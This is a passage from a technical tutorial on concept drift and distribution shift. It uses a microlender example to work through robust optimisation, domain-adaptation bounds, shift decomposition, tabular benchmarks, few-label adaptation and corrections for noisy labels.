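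Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training, plain worst-case training and the grouped version on eight datasets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. They measured the ordinary error and the error under the worst change in class frequencies within that radius, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Four of the datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | ERM: ordinary / worst case | Plain DRO: ordinary / worst case | Grouped DRO: ordinary / worst case |
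|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% / 30.4% | 15.4% / 30.4% | 18.7% / 19.1% |
| Blood | 22.4% / 62.3% | 26.7% / 53.5% | 33.4% / 36.7% |
| Letter | 14.3% / 36.6% | 15.2% / 34.7% | 19.3% / 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |

Plain worst-case training had a lower worst-case error than ERM on Blood and Letter, the same on Adult, and a higher one on the other five datasets. The grouped version had the lowest on every dataset except Satimage, where it tied with ERM. When the groups were subtypes within each class, the grouped version was best and the plain version worst on all four datasets tested. This protection can greatly increase ordinary error, which rose from 17.5% to 34.2% on Letter in the subtype experiment. The test shifts were exactly the kind that the grouped method trains for, so the results show that it works as designed, but not that it withstands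 other changes.

A worst case over groups can cover some concept drift, because a change in the groups' shares can change P(Y|X). In the first section, a quarter of L customers had steady jobs and repaid at 85%, while the rest repaid at 25%. Suppose the old records include employment, but the lender won't know it for new applicants. The lender thinks that between a quarter and three quarters of L customers in the new market have steady jobs, and that H customers are still half of the total. Between 40% and 70% of L customers may then repay. Lending only to H customers errs in up to 40% of cases, and lending to everyone in up to 35%. Without a lottery, the min-max choice is now to lend to everyone, which ordinary training would not choose. Tossing a coin for each L customer would lower the worst case to 30%. The set changed the decision because the lender specified which groups matter and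 how far their shares can move, information that the distribution of top-ups and repayments does not contain.

### When every relationship is allowed

A cautious developer might refuse to make any such assumption and allow every P(Y|X). Suppose the lender accepts a customer with features x with probability t. If all such customers default, its error on them is t, and if they all repay, its error is 1 − t. The larger of the two is smallest at t = 1/2, so the best rule tosses a coin for every customer and guarantees an error of 50%, whatever the mix of customers. A deterministic rule guarantees nothing, because the adversary can make all its decisions wrong.

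This calculation does not use the training records, so a lender with a million records gets the same rule and the same guarantee as a lender with none. With K possible labels, the best guarantee is an error of 1 − 1/K, achieved by choosing a label uniformly at random.

Liu and Ziebart's method also lets the adversary choose P(Y|X). It avoids this outcome only because, under covariate shift, it can constrain the adversary using statistics from the training data.

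### Two markets that look the same

The lender might try to narrow the possibilities by studying the new market's customers before lending to them. This worked under prior shift because the lender could infer the overall repayment rate from the share of H customers, but under concept drift that share may provide no information about repayment.

The lender could face either of two new markets, A or B, each with equal numbers of H and L customers. In A, 90% of H customers and 40% of L customers repay, as at home. In B every outcome is reversed, so 10% of H customers and 60% of L customers repay. Accepting an H customer is therefore a mistake 10% of the time in A and 90% of the time in B, which adds up to 100%. The same total holds for refusing an H customer and for either decision about an L customer, so any rule's error rates in A and B also add up to 100%. For instance, lending only to H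 customers is wrong in 25% of cases in A and 75% in B. Whatever rule the lender uses, its error rate must be at least 50% in one of the two markets.

Before anyone repays or defaults, the two markets produce identical data. The lender could not tell them apart even with ten million unlabelled customers or a better algorithm, because any algorithm has to return the same rule when given the same data.

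Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used this kind of argument to test the assumptions of domain adaptation, the field that studies learning from labelled cases in one setting and unlabelled cases in another. They considered three common assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The two feature distributions are close, in the sense that they give similar probability to every region where two candidate rules disagree.
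- Some candidate rule has a low error in both settings.

They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions is not enough. For any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, the target cases can be labelled in a way that meets both assumptions but gives the algorithm an error of at least 50%, with a probability of at least 50%.

One construction places cases on a line at tiny, equal intervals, with training cases at the odd positions and target cases at the even ones. The candidate rules are thresholds, which give one label to the left of some point and the other label to the right. Because the intervals are so small, the two feature distributions are almost the same for these rules. All training cases have label 0. The target cases all have label 1 in one scenario and label 0 in the other. The learner receives the same data in both scenarios, so its errors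 in the two sum to 1.

Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no position occurs in both settings. Assuming that the relationship is unchanged does not restrict the possible labels for cases that never appear in training. These theorems are therefore about unseen cases rather than concept drift itself. Under concept drift, the same ambiguity extends to cases that training covered well, such as the lender's H and L customers.

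Earlier work had shown that closeness and a good common rule are sufficient together, so assuming covariate shift adds nothing when both hold and cannot replace either. Requiring a good common rule in effect limits harmful concept drift. For the home market and the reversed market of the first section, the best common rule is to lend to everyone, which has an error of 35% in each market, or 70% in total. The lender could not calculate this total without repayment records from the new market.

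Ben-David and colleagues also show how correcting for covariate shift can increase error. Suppose training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0, and all others have label 1. Each available rule predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only the cases above 0.9. All target cases lie above 0.9, so reweighting moves the threshold to 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have changed to 0. The labelled training data and the unlabelled target data are identical in both versions.

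Larger samples help under stronger assumptions, but they may have to be very large. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of cases needed can grow without bound as the number of possible feature values increases, even if a small, known class contains a perfect rule for the target. Most of these cases can be unlabelled and come from the target setting, so unlabelled data are valuable when other assumptions already connect the two relationships.

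### A bound with a term for the relationship

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a bound that separates the change in features from the change in relationship. For two possible labels, write η_P(x) and η_Q(x) for the probability of a positive label in training and in the target setting. Then, for any rule h in the class under study,

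$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+d(P_X,Q_X)+\min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P_X}\big|\eta_P-\eta_Q\big|,\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}\big|\eta_P-\eta_Q\big|\Big\}.$$

The first term is the training error. The second is a distance between the feature distributions, which we can estimate from unlabelled data alone. The third, the labelling-function term, is the average difference between the two feature-label relationships, and it is zero under covariate shift.

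When the lender moves to the reversed market, the training error is 25%, the mix of customers stays the same, and each group's repayment rate changes by 50 percentage points. The bound is therefore 25% + 0 + 50% = 75%, which equals the error of lending only to H customers there. The entire increase comes from the change in repayment rates, which the lender can't estimate without new repayment records.

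Other bounds have the same gap. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) tabulate learning bounds in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, and 16 of the 24 entries contain a term that cannot be estimated. Measuring this term usually takes at least some labelled target data.

Zhao and colleagues use their analysis to criticise a popular method that makes the second term small. The method trains a network to transform the features so that training and target cases look alike, while keeping the training error low. In their counterexample, training features lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target features lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A rule that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect in both settings. The transformation adds 1 to every training feature and subtracts 1 from every target feature. Both sets then lie between 0 and 1 and match exactly, but the training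 label is 1 in the upper half and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any rule's training and target errors now sum to 1, as in the opposite-labels problem, even though the original problem was solvable.

Zhao and colleagues saw signs of a similar effect with real images. They trained a network to recognise digits in one collection while matching its features to those of a second collection. Its accuracy on the second collection rose in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined, although its training accuracy kept rising. They link the decline to differences in how often each digit occurs in the two collections. They prove that if class frequencies differ, a classifier that uses perfectly matched features cannot have a very low error in both settings.

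Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out a further problem with the labelling-function term. Customers with no top-ups have no old repayment rate, so if the new market contains them, the average gap over that market can take almost any value, depending on the rate one fills in. Chen and Xia instead pair training cases with nearby target cases, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total movement needed to turn one feature distribution into the other, plus a penalty that makes the pairing unique. They then average the distance between the label distributions within each pair. This average is well defined even when the two settings share no feature values, and they give a new error bound that can be estimated from labelled samples from both settings. Measuring the drift this way still requires some target labels.

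### Sets that can change labels

The reachability problem is specific to sets that only reweight. A Wasserstein set can include cases that never occurred. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move between cases to turn one into the other. A simple way to measure the distance from (x, y) to (x′, y′) is to take the distance between x and x′ and add a fixed amount κ if the labels differ. With a radius r, the adversary can then flip the labels of up to a fraction r/κ of all cases. Even if every H customer repaid in training, the adversary can make 40% of them default. These are 20% of all customers, so the change uses 0.2κ of the radius.

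Even if the adversary can reach the new relationship, worst-case training may still choose the same rule as ordinary training. Suppose the adversary can change labels but not features, and the loss counts mistakes. Flipping the label of any correctly predicted case adds one mistake and uses the same amount of the adversary's budget. The worst-case error of every deterministic rule is therefore its training error plus r/κ, up to 100%, so the rules again rank as they did in training.

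Logistic regression, which fits a linear score and converts it into a probability, shows what happens when features can move as well. Code the label as +1 or −1, let β be the coefficients on the features, and let the margin m be the label times the score, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Flipping the label changes m to −m and raises the loss by exactly m, so the adversary gains most by flipping the most confident correct predictions. Moving the features by one unit raises the loss by at most the length of β, written ‖β‖. If features can take any values, the worst-case problem becomes

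$$\min_{\beta}\;\frac1n\sum_i\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\min_{\lambda\ge\|\beta\|}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\,m_i-\lambda\kappa)\Big\},$$

where λ is the price the adversary puts on each unit of its budget. If κ is larger than the distance of every correctly predicted training case from the decision boundary, flipping labels never pays. The second part is then just r‖β‖, a familiar penalty that keeps coefficients small. With a smaller κ, the problem also penalises confident predictions directly.

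This penalty can change the lender's decision. Suppose L customers are at −1 and H customers at +1 on a top-up scale, the intercept is free, and κ is so large that labels never flip. The model then predicts repayment rates of 90% − r for H customers and 40% + r for L customers, until both reach 65% at r = 0.25. Once r passes 0.1, the prediction for L customers is above 50%, and the lender lends to everyone. The lender's error rises from 25% to 35% at home but falls from 75% to 35% in the reversed market. The protection comes from relying less on top-ups. The model can't learn that the relationship has reversed, and the right values of r and κ depend on how much the new market differs, which the home records do not show.

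Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) make this dependence explicit in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. For ordinary training, their bound on the excess loss in the target setting grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the training and target distributions. For worst-case training, the bound instead uses the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set, plus a penalty that grows with the radius. A larger radius brings the set closer to the target but makes the model more cautious, so choosing it well takes some knowledge of the shift. Their comparison favours worst-case training when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. When the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, it can favour robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss can grow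 with distance from the training data. They also note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information beyond the training sample.

### Where the uncertainty set comes from

*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) makes precise what all of these sets have in common. If a model is at a local minimum of the worst-case loss over a finite set of distributions, then some mixture of those distributions has an average loss whose gradient at the model is zero. If no weighted average of the gradients of the losses under these distributions were zero, a small change to the model would lower all the losses at once, including the highest, so the model would not be at a minimum.

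If the loss is convex, any point with zero gradient is a minimum, so ordinary training on the right mixture would also produce the model that worst-case training gives. This result extends to infinite sets of distributions under technical conditions that are easier to meet when the data are bounded. Conversely, a model that minimizes the average loss on any mixture also solves some worst-case problem, provided the developer may subtract a constant from the loss under each distribution before taking the maximum. Without convexity the equivalence can fail, because a point with zero gradient may be a maximum of the average loss.

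The constants matter in practice. If one distribution consists of photographs from bad cameras, its loss will be high under every model and will dominate the maximum. Training then sacrifices accuracy on the other distributions for small gains on the bad photographs. Słowik and Bottou suggest subtracting the lowest loss that a model can achieve on each distribution alone, which resembles the regret criterion in the previous section. They conclude that DRO moves the original problem into the choice of distributions and constants rather than solving it.

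For the same reason, worst-case training can still work under concept drift. Suppose the lender has repayment records from both the home market and the reversed one, and expects the next market to resemble one of them. Lending only to H customers errs in 25% of cases in one market and 75% in the other, and lending only to L customers reverses these error rates. Lending to everyone errs in 35% of cases in both markets, and no rule has a lower worst-case error rate. Ordinary training on an equal mixture of the two sets of records also leads to lending to everyone, since 65% of each group repay in the mixture.

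The home records alone give no reason to prepare for this reversal rather than any other change. Choosing the uncertainty set requires information from outside the training distribution, whether that is data from a second market, knowledge of groups whose shares may change, or a defensible limit on how far P(Y|X) can move.

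## Finding out whether the relationship has changed

No amount of unlabelled data can show the lender that repayment rates have changed. According to *Explanation Shift* (2023), even watching a model's inputs and predictions together is not enough to monitor for change. The lender needs labels from the target setting, which it can collect by lending to a random sample of new customers and waiting to see who repays. The sample has to include L customers, whom its rule would refuse, so the lender must expect to lose money on some of these loans.

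### Splitting the loss of accuracy

Suppose H customers make up 25% of the new market, and the old rule of lending only to H is wrong in 45% of cases there, compared with 25% at home. If each group still repaid at its old rate, the rule would be wrong in 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 40% = 32.5% of cases. The new mix of customers explains 7.5 points of the 20-point rise, and the other 12.5 points come from a change in the feature-label relationship. L customers still repay at 40%, but the rate among H customers has fallen from 90% to 40%.

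This calculation needs an old error rate for every kind of customer in the new market, so it breaks down if some of them have no top-ups. The method of Cai and colleagues, DIstribution Shift DEcomposition (DISDE), avoids the problem by comparing the two relationships on a shared feature distribution S, which favours feature values that are common in both settings:

$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

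A value that is missing from either setting gets no weight. Write R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the model's expected loss on cases with features x under the old and the new relationship. The total change in loss is then a sum of three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[R_P]}_{\text{mix, }P\to S}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{relationship}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_Q]}_{\text{mix, }S\to Q}$$

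Each part points to a different remedy. Cai and colleagues checked this on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew which part should be large.

| Large part | Shift they created | Remedy | Accuracy in the target setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, P → S | Training data with too many people aged 25 or under | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |
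| Relationship | Model trained in West Virginia without data on education, used in Maryland | Add education to the features | 61% → 70% |
| Mix, S → Q | Training data with nobody over 25 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |

To estimate the parts, one trains a classifier to tell home cases from target cases, as for importance weights. With equal numbers of each, one weights every home case by the classifier's probability that it came from the target setting, and every target case by the probability that it came from home. These weights cannot exceed 1, whereas importance weights can be very large. *WhyShift*, a free Python package from Tsinghua University and Columbia University, includes a function for the decomposition.

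The size of each part depends on the mix used for the comparison. For the lender, S contains 35.7% H customers. On that mix the rule errs in 29.3% of cases under the old relationship and 47.1% under the new one, so DISDE attributes 17.9 points to the relationship and only 2.1 to the mix. The simpler calculation gave 12.5 and 7.5. DISDE attributes more to the relationship because the relationship changed only for H customers, who are more common in S than in the new market. Cai and colleagues found that the choice of shared distribution made little difference to their qualitative conclusions, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

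The relationship part also measures the harm to one particular model, so it can be zero even when repayment rates have changed. If 60% of H customers and 30% of L customers repaid in the new market, the rule's error rate would be 32.5%, as expected from the mix alone. Comparing repayment rates group by group is therefore also worthwhile.

That comparison also helps to separate concept drift from prior shift, which shows up in DISDE as a change in the relationship too. By Bayes' rule, prior shift multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor in every group. Here the odds fell from 9 to 0.67 among H customers and stayed at 0.67 among L customers, so prior shift cannot explain the change.

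### What 250 labels can show

Assume that the lender knows its home error rates and the new mix precisely, and has repayment records for 250 randomly chosen new customers. The 95% margin of error on the 45% error rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{250}}\approx 6.2\ \text{points}.$$

The relationship therefore accounts for between 6 and 19 points of the rise, so the lender can be confident that it has changed. A change that added only 3 or 4 points would probably go unnoticed. The margin of error falls to about 3 points with 1,000 labels and rises to 17 with 32.

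Deciding what to do about the change takes more data than detecting it. Only about 62 of the 250 customers are H, so the lender can only estimate that group's repayment rate as between 28% and 52%. The rate has clearly fallen from 90%, but the lender can't be sure that it is below 50%, the point at which it should stop lending to them. If half of the 250 labels had come from H customers, the range would be 31% to 49%, and the lender would know to stop. It therefore helps to find out early which cases have changed and to collect the remaining labels from those cases.

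### How often the relationship is to blame

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic. They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has 22 settings, each with one source of training data and one or more targets. They examined seven settings closely. Six are natural and contain 169 source-target pairs in total, and the seventh is an artificial covariate shift from younger to older Californians.

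The table shows one pair from each setting. The accuracy loss and its decomposition are for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. R² is the share of variation in target accuracy that a linear fit on source accuracy explains, across all methods and configurations. The last three columns show target accuracy.

| Prediction and shift | Points lost | Due to relationship | R² | Ordinary network | DRO methods | XGBoost |
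|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 | 68.9% | 71.0–73.2% | 71.7% |
| Same address as a year ago, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 | 76.4% | 78.3–78.6% | 71.2% |
| Long taxi ride, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 | 73.8% | 73.0–74.3% | 73.0% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 | 66.4% | 59.4–66.9% | 70.1% |
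| Severe accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 | 63.5% | 63.9–64.8% | 65.4% |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 | 70.5% | 64.2–70.7% | 71.6% |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 | 81.6% | 80.6–81.6% | 81.6% |

Liu and colleagues give two figures for how often a change in the relationship is the main cause of a large loss. They report 80% in their introduction and 87.2% later, both as shares of 169 pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy. But their appendix shows that 169 is the number of all pairs in these settings. The 87.2% is the share among the pairs that did lose more than 8 points, and the published percentages imply that there were at least 47 of these.

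The 80% probably comes from a different count in the appendix, which covers all 22 settings and every loss above 5 points. In that count, a change in the relationship is the main cause of the loss in 280 of 350 pairs, or 80%. The count mistakenly lists 31 pairs for a setting with only 13 target states. Without that setting, the share is 85%. On any of these counts, a change in the relationship was the main cause of most large losses in this collection.

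The DRO methods gave no reliable protection. The fairest comparison is with the ordinary network, on which they are built. All of them beat it in Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Oregon, but most did worse in Louisiana and in New York in 2017. Plain logistic regression matched the best of them in Puerto Rico, at 73.2%, and beat them all in Oregon, at 67.7%. The DRO results also varied greatly with settings such as the size of the uncertainty set. They improved notably when Liu and colleagues chose those settings using labelled target data, which fits the earlier argument that the home data cannot determine the right radius. Methods based on causal features, another common proposal, did not help on the tabular datasets in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024).

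Earlier studies, mostly of images, had found that target accuracy rises almost linearly with source accuracy across models. In the table, this holds fairly well when a change in the mix causes most of the loss, and poorly when a change in the relationship does. In Oregon, source accuracy explains 4% of the variation in target accuracy, so there is little reason to expect the model that performs best on the source data to also perform best on the target data.

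About 41% of the Californians in the data earn $50,000 or more, but only 10.6% of the Puerto Ricans do. Predicting an income below $50,000 for everyone in Puerto Rico would be right 89.4% of the time, while the best of the 22 methods reached 73.6%, so this simplest baseline is worth checking. Because P(Y) changes so much, prior shift may well explain part of what DISDE attributes to a change in the relationship.

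### What later studies found

The 2023 WhyShift result came from a few economic and traffic datasets. In an August 2025 revision, Liu and colleagues extended the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind, and robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, examined 7,650 pairs of US states and territories and again found mainly changes in P(Y|X). This is not independent confirmation, because the two studies share a census source, a decomposition and some researchers.

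*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), from a different group, reports different results. It compared 19 methods on 15 tasks from areas such as health, education and finance. One task, similar to the lender's, is to predict whether people will repay a home-equity credit line. Models train on applicants whom an outside scorer rated low-risk and are tested on riskier ones. The better of the two tree-based baselines, XGBoost and a similar method, lost 22.6 points on this task.

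Across all tasks and methods, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. The drop in accuracy from source to target had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in P(Y), but was not clearly related to covariate shift or concept shift. No method consistently beat the tree-based baselines, and the robust methods reduced the drop mostly by being less accurate on the source data.

These results conflict with WhyShift less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues pooled tasks of very different difficulty, and a task that is easy in the source domain is often easy in the target domain too, which by itself produces a correlation between the two accuracies. WhyShift compared models within a single source-target pair, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. A change in P(Y) can also come from a new mix of inputs, prior shift or concept drift, so its link with lost accuracy doesn't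 rule out any of them.

Gardner and colleagues also stress that they could measure concept shift only approximately. Their measure ranges from 0.01 for one task to 47 billion for another, and it has a correlation of 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift. It hardly separates the two kinds of shift, so the lack of a clear link with concept shift is weak evidence.

Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports two scores on each of five tabular datasets. On average, three DRO methods were 2 to 3 points below an ordinary network on one score, and between 1.5 points below and 3.2 points above it on the other. These tests changed the shares of groups, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of concept drift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proposes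 a new way to estimate and explain performance under shift. It separately tests covariate shifts, joint shifts in features and labels, and natural shifts between states and years, which makes it easier to see which kind of change a method can handle.

### Images and text

Liu and colleagues expect changes in P(Y|X) to be rarer in images and text, because the input usually contains most of what determines the label. People label a photograph by looking at it, so a picture of a bridge should get the same label in any country unless the labelling is careless. A row of census data leaves out much of what determines a person's income. The argument is plausible, but their benchmark contains only tables and so does not test it.

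Cai and colleagues provide a partial test with satellite images, classifying how people use land or buildings. The training images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of world regions. They applied DISDE to the features from a network's last hidden layer rather than to the pixels. For an ordinary network, most of the drop in performance came from a change in the mix of these features, as the argument predicts.

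They then tried a network trained to make source and target features look alike, the approach that Zhao and colleagues criticised. Less of this network's loss came from the mix, but much more came from the relationship between features and labels, and its target accuracy was no better. So the relationship between a network's features and the labels may change even if the relationship between pixels and labels is stable. This result comes from one dataset, which contains no text.

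The argument also applies only to labels that a person could determine from the input. If a model uses satellite images to predict household income, or the wording of an application to predict repayment, the input leaves out many of the label's causes, as tabular data does. Regional names for soft drinks are a similar case in language.

### Locating the change

Liu and colleagues also propose an algorithm for finding the cases whose relationship has changed most:

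1. Train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, and use it to weight both sets towards the shared distribution.
2. Fit one model to the weighted source data and another to the weighted target data.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts how far the two models' predictions differ for given features.
4. Report the branches of the tree where the difference is large.

With the lender's data, the tree would split customers by top-ups and show a gap of 50 points for H customers and none for L customers.

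Liu and colleagues tried this on the income task with 20,000 Californians and 4,000 Puerto Ricans. The tree identified a region of college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. They then added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data, drawn either at random or only from this region. For five standard methods, cases from the region helped more than random ones. Results were similar with 100, 200 and 300 cases.

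The comparison shows where labels are most useful, but it understates how many are needed to find that out. Liu and colleagues identified the region using labels for 4,000 Puerto Ricans, not 250. In tests with smaller samples, they found that XGBoost easily overfitted the target data, so they used a different tree method to find the region. They describe the case study as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

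Researchers can also use the region to guess which feature is missing. Many jobs in the region depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census. The loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no significant difference when they moved the model from California to South Dakota. The tree could only identify the region, and the researchers needed their own knowledge of Puerto Rico to guess the cause.

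### Adapting with a few dozen labels

Retraining only on a few target labels is risky. A random sample of 32 new customers would contain about eight H customers. Even though only 40% of H customers repay, there is about a 41% chance that at least half of those eight would repay, and the lender might then keep lending to the group.

A common compromise is to combine the two sources of data:

$$\min_h\;\alpha\,\hat R_Q(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat R_P(h)$$

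Here the hats mark average losses on the labelled cases and α is the weight on the target data. Zeng and colleagues use a standard bound to explain the trade-off. The part of the bound that comes from the shift is proportional to 1 − α, so a higher α reduces it. The part that comes from sampling noise is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}},$$

where β is the share of labelled cases that come from the target. With 32 target cases and 20,000 source cases, α = 1 removes the shift part but makes the noise 25 times as large as when α = β. With α = 0.1 the noise is only 2.7 times as large, but 90% of the shift part remains. A few dozen labels can therefore adjust a model, but not replace what it learned at home, unless the old and new relationships are already close in terms of the features it uses.

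Zeng and colleagues tried to bring them closer with a language model. They wrote out each row of census data as text, such as "The [feature name] is [value]", and had the model turn the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They hoped the model's general knowledge would make up for some of the missing variables. They then trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 source cases and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 32 labelled target cases. They used another 32 target labels to choose the settings, so the method used 64 in all. They measured performance with the macro F1 score, which gives both labels equal importance even if one is rare.

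Before fine-tuning, in the 500 pairs with the largest change in the relationship, the embeddings raised the network's average score by 2.4 points on the income task and 9.9 points on the change-of-address task, but lowered it on the public health insurance task. Fine-tuning on target labels then raised the insurance score in those 500 pairs by 5.4 points, to 2.2 points above XGBoost. The average gain from fine-tuning over all 2,550 insurance pairs was only 1.2 points, so the target labels helped most where the relationship had changed most.

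Zeng and colleagues also counted how often each method came first, among the pairs where the winner led by more than one point:

| Task | Embeddings, no fine-tuning | Embeddings, fine-tuned on 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

Using half of the 64 labels for fine-tuning was clearly better than using them all to choose the settings for address changes and insurance, but made little difference for income. Adding an embedding of Wikipedia text about each state's economy helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The choice of fine-tuning technique mattered less, although one technique did several points worse on insurance.

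The number of labels needed can be higher than 64, because the 32 cases used to choose settings contained equal numbers of both labels. In Puerto Rico, where 10.6% of the people in the data have high incomes, it would take about 150 random labels to find 16 people with high incomes. All three tasks also concern US residents and use features with clear names, which suits a language model. The model would have much less information if a lender's data contained only the amount of airtime that customers buy.

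## Correcting a difference in how labels and features are measured

Sometimes P(Y|X) changes only in the records. Customers repay as they always did, but staff or systems record something different. If the lender knows how the records differ from the facts, it can convert the recorded relationship into the one it wants instead of learning a new one.

With label error, the record shows the wrong value, as when a payment system loses a repayment. A proxy label may be accurate but describe something other than what the user cares about. Features can also differ because two settings measure them with different instruments or conventions. For example, one country's system might count all top-ups, while another's counts only those bought through an app.

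Write a tilde over whatever the record shows. A faulty or proxy label turns the true relationship into a mixture:

$$P(\tilde Y=\tilde y\mid X=x)=\sum_y P(\tilde Y=\tilde y\mid Y=y,X=x)\,P(Y=y\mid X=x)$$

A faulty feature mixes the relationships of different kinds of customer, provided the fault does not depend on Y among customers with the same true X:

$$P(Y\mid \tilde X=\tilde x)=\sum_x P(Y\mid X=x)\,P(X=x\mid \tilde X=\tilde x)$$

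### From recorded rates to true rates

Suppose the lender's home records miss half of all defaults and wrongly flag 5% of repayers as defaulters. Let r(x) be the true default rate among customers with features x, β the miss rate and α the false-alarm rate. Recorded defaults are the real ones that the records caught plus the repayments they flagged by mistake:

$$\tilde r(x)=(1-\beta)\,r(x)+\alpha\,(1-r(x))=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,r(x)+\alpha$$

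Solving for the true rate gives

$$r(x)=\frac{\tilde r(x)-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

The true default rates of 10% for H customers and 60% for L customers appear in the records as 9.5% and 32%. A lender that refuses any group whose recorded rate is above 50% will therefore lend to everyone, and err in 35% of cases instead of 25% with the true rates. It would lend even to a group in which everyone defaulted, because that group's recorded rate would be only 50%. The inverse formula recovers the true rates: (9.5% − 5%)/0.45 = 10% and (32% − 5%)/0.45 = 60%.

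Testing the rule on held-back records does not reveal the problem, because those records have the same faults. Lending to everyone appears wrong in about 21% of those records, while lending only to H customers, which is the better rule, appears wrong in about 39%.

Changing the mix of customers cannot fix this. A weight on L customers multiplies their recorded defaults and repayments equally, so their recorded default rate stays at 32%. Lending to everyone remains the best rule for every mix according to the recorded data, so worst-case training over mixes also chooses it. The change is not a prior shift either, because the odds of default change by different factors in the two groups, 0.94 for H customers and 0.31 for L customers.

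The inverse requires α + β to be below 1. If they add up to 1, every group has the same recorded rate, α, and the labels carry no information about X. As the sum approaches 1, the division magnifies sampling noise. In this example, the lender needs about 4.5 times as many faulty records of L customers as accurate ones to estimate their default rate equally well.

### Training a model on faulty labels

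With two groups, the lender can correct each rate by hand. With hundreds of features, few customers share the same values, so Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct the loss instead. With label 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, the corrected losses for a prediction t are

$$\tilde\ell(t,1)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\ell(t,1)-\beta\,\ell(t,0)}{1-\alpha-\beta},\qquad \tilde\ell(t,0)=\frac{(1-\beta)\,\ell(t,0)-\alpha\,\ell(t,1)}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

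If each mistake costs 1, the lender's corrected losses are:

| Decision | Record shows a default | Record shows a repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Lend | 2.11 | −0.11 |
| Refuse | −1.11 | 1.11 |

A true defaulter is equally likely to have either record, so the average corrected loss from lending to one is 0.5 × 2.11 − 0.5 × 0.11 = 1, which matches the true loss. For a true repayer, the 5% chance of a loss of 2.11 cancels the 95% chance of −0.11, so the average is zero. The corrected loss therefore equals the true loss on average for any model, and developers can minimise it in the usual way.

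Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method for anyone who needs decisions rather than probabilities. A true default rate of 50% appears in these records as 27.5%, so the lender should refuse groups whose recorded default rate is above 27.5%. The lender can get the same effect by giving recorded defaults a weight of 0.725 and recorded repayments a weight of 0.275 during training. These weights depend on the recorded label, unlike weights that adjust the mix of customers, and choosing them requires knowing the error rates.

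For more than two labels, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) puts the error rates in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a case with true label i is recorded as j. Multiplying the list of losses by the inverse of this matrix gives the corrected losses. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missing labels as a special case of the same problem, in which labels may be omitted but are never wrongly added, so α is zero.

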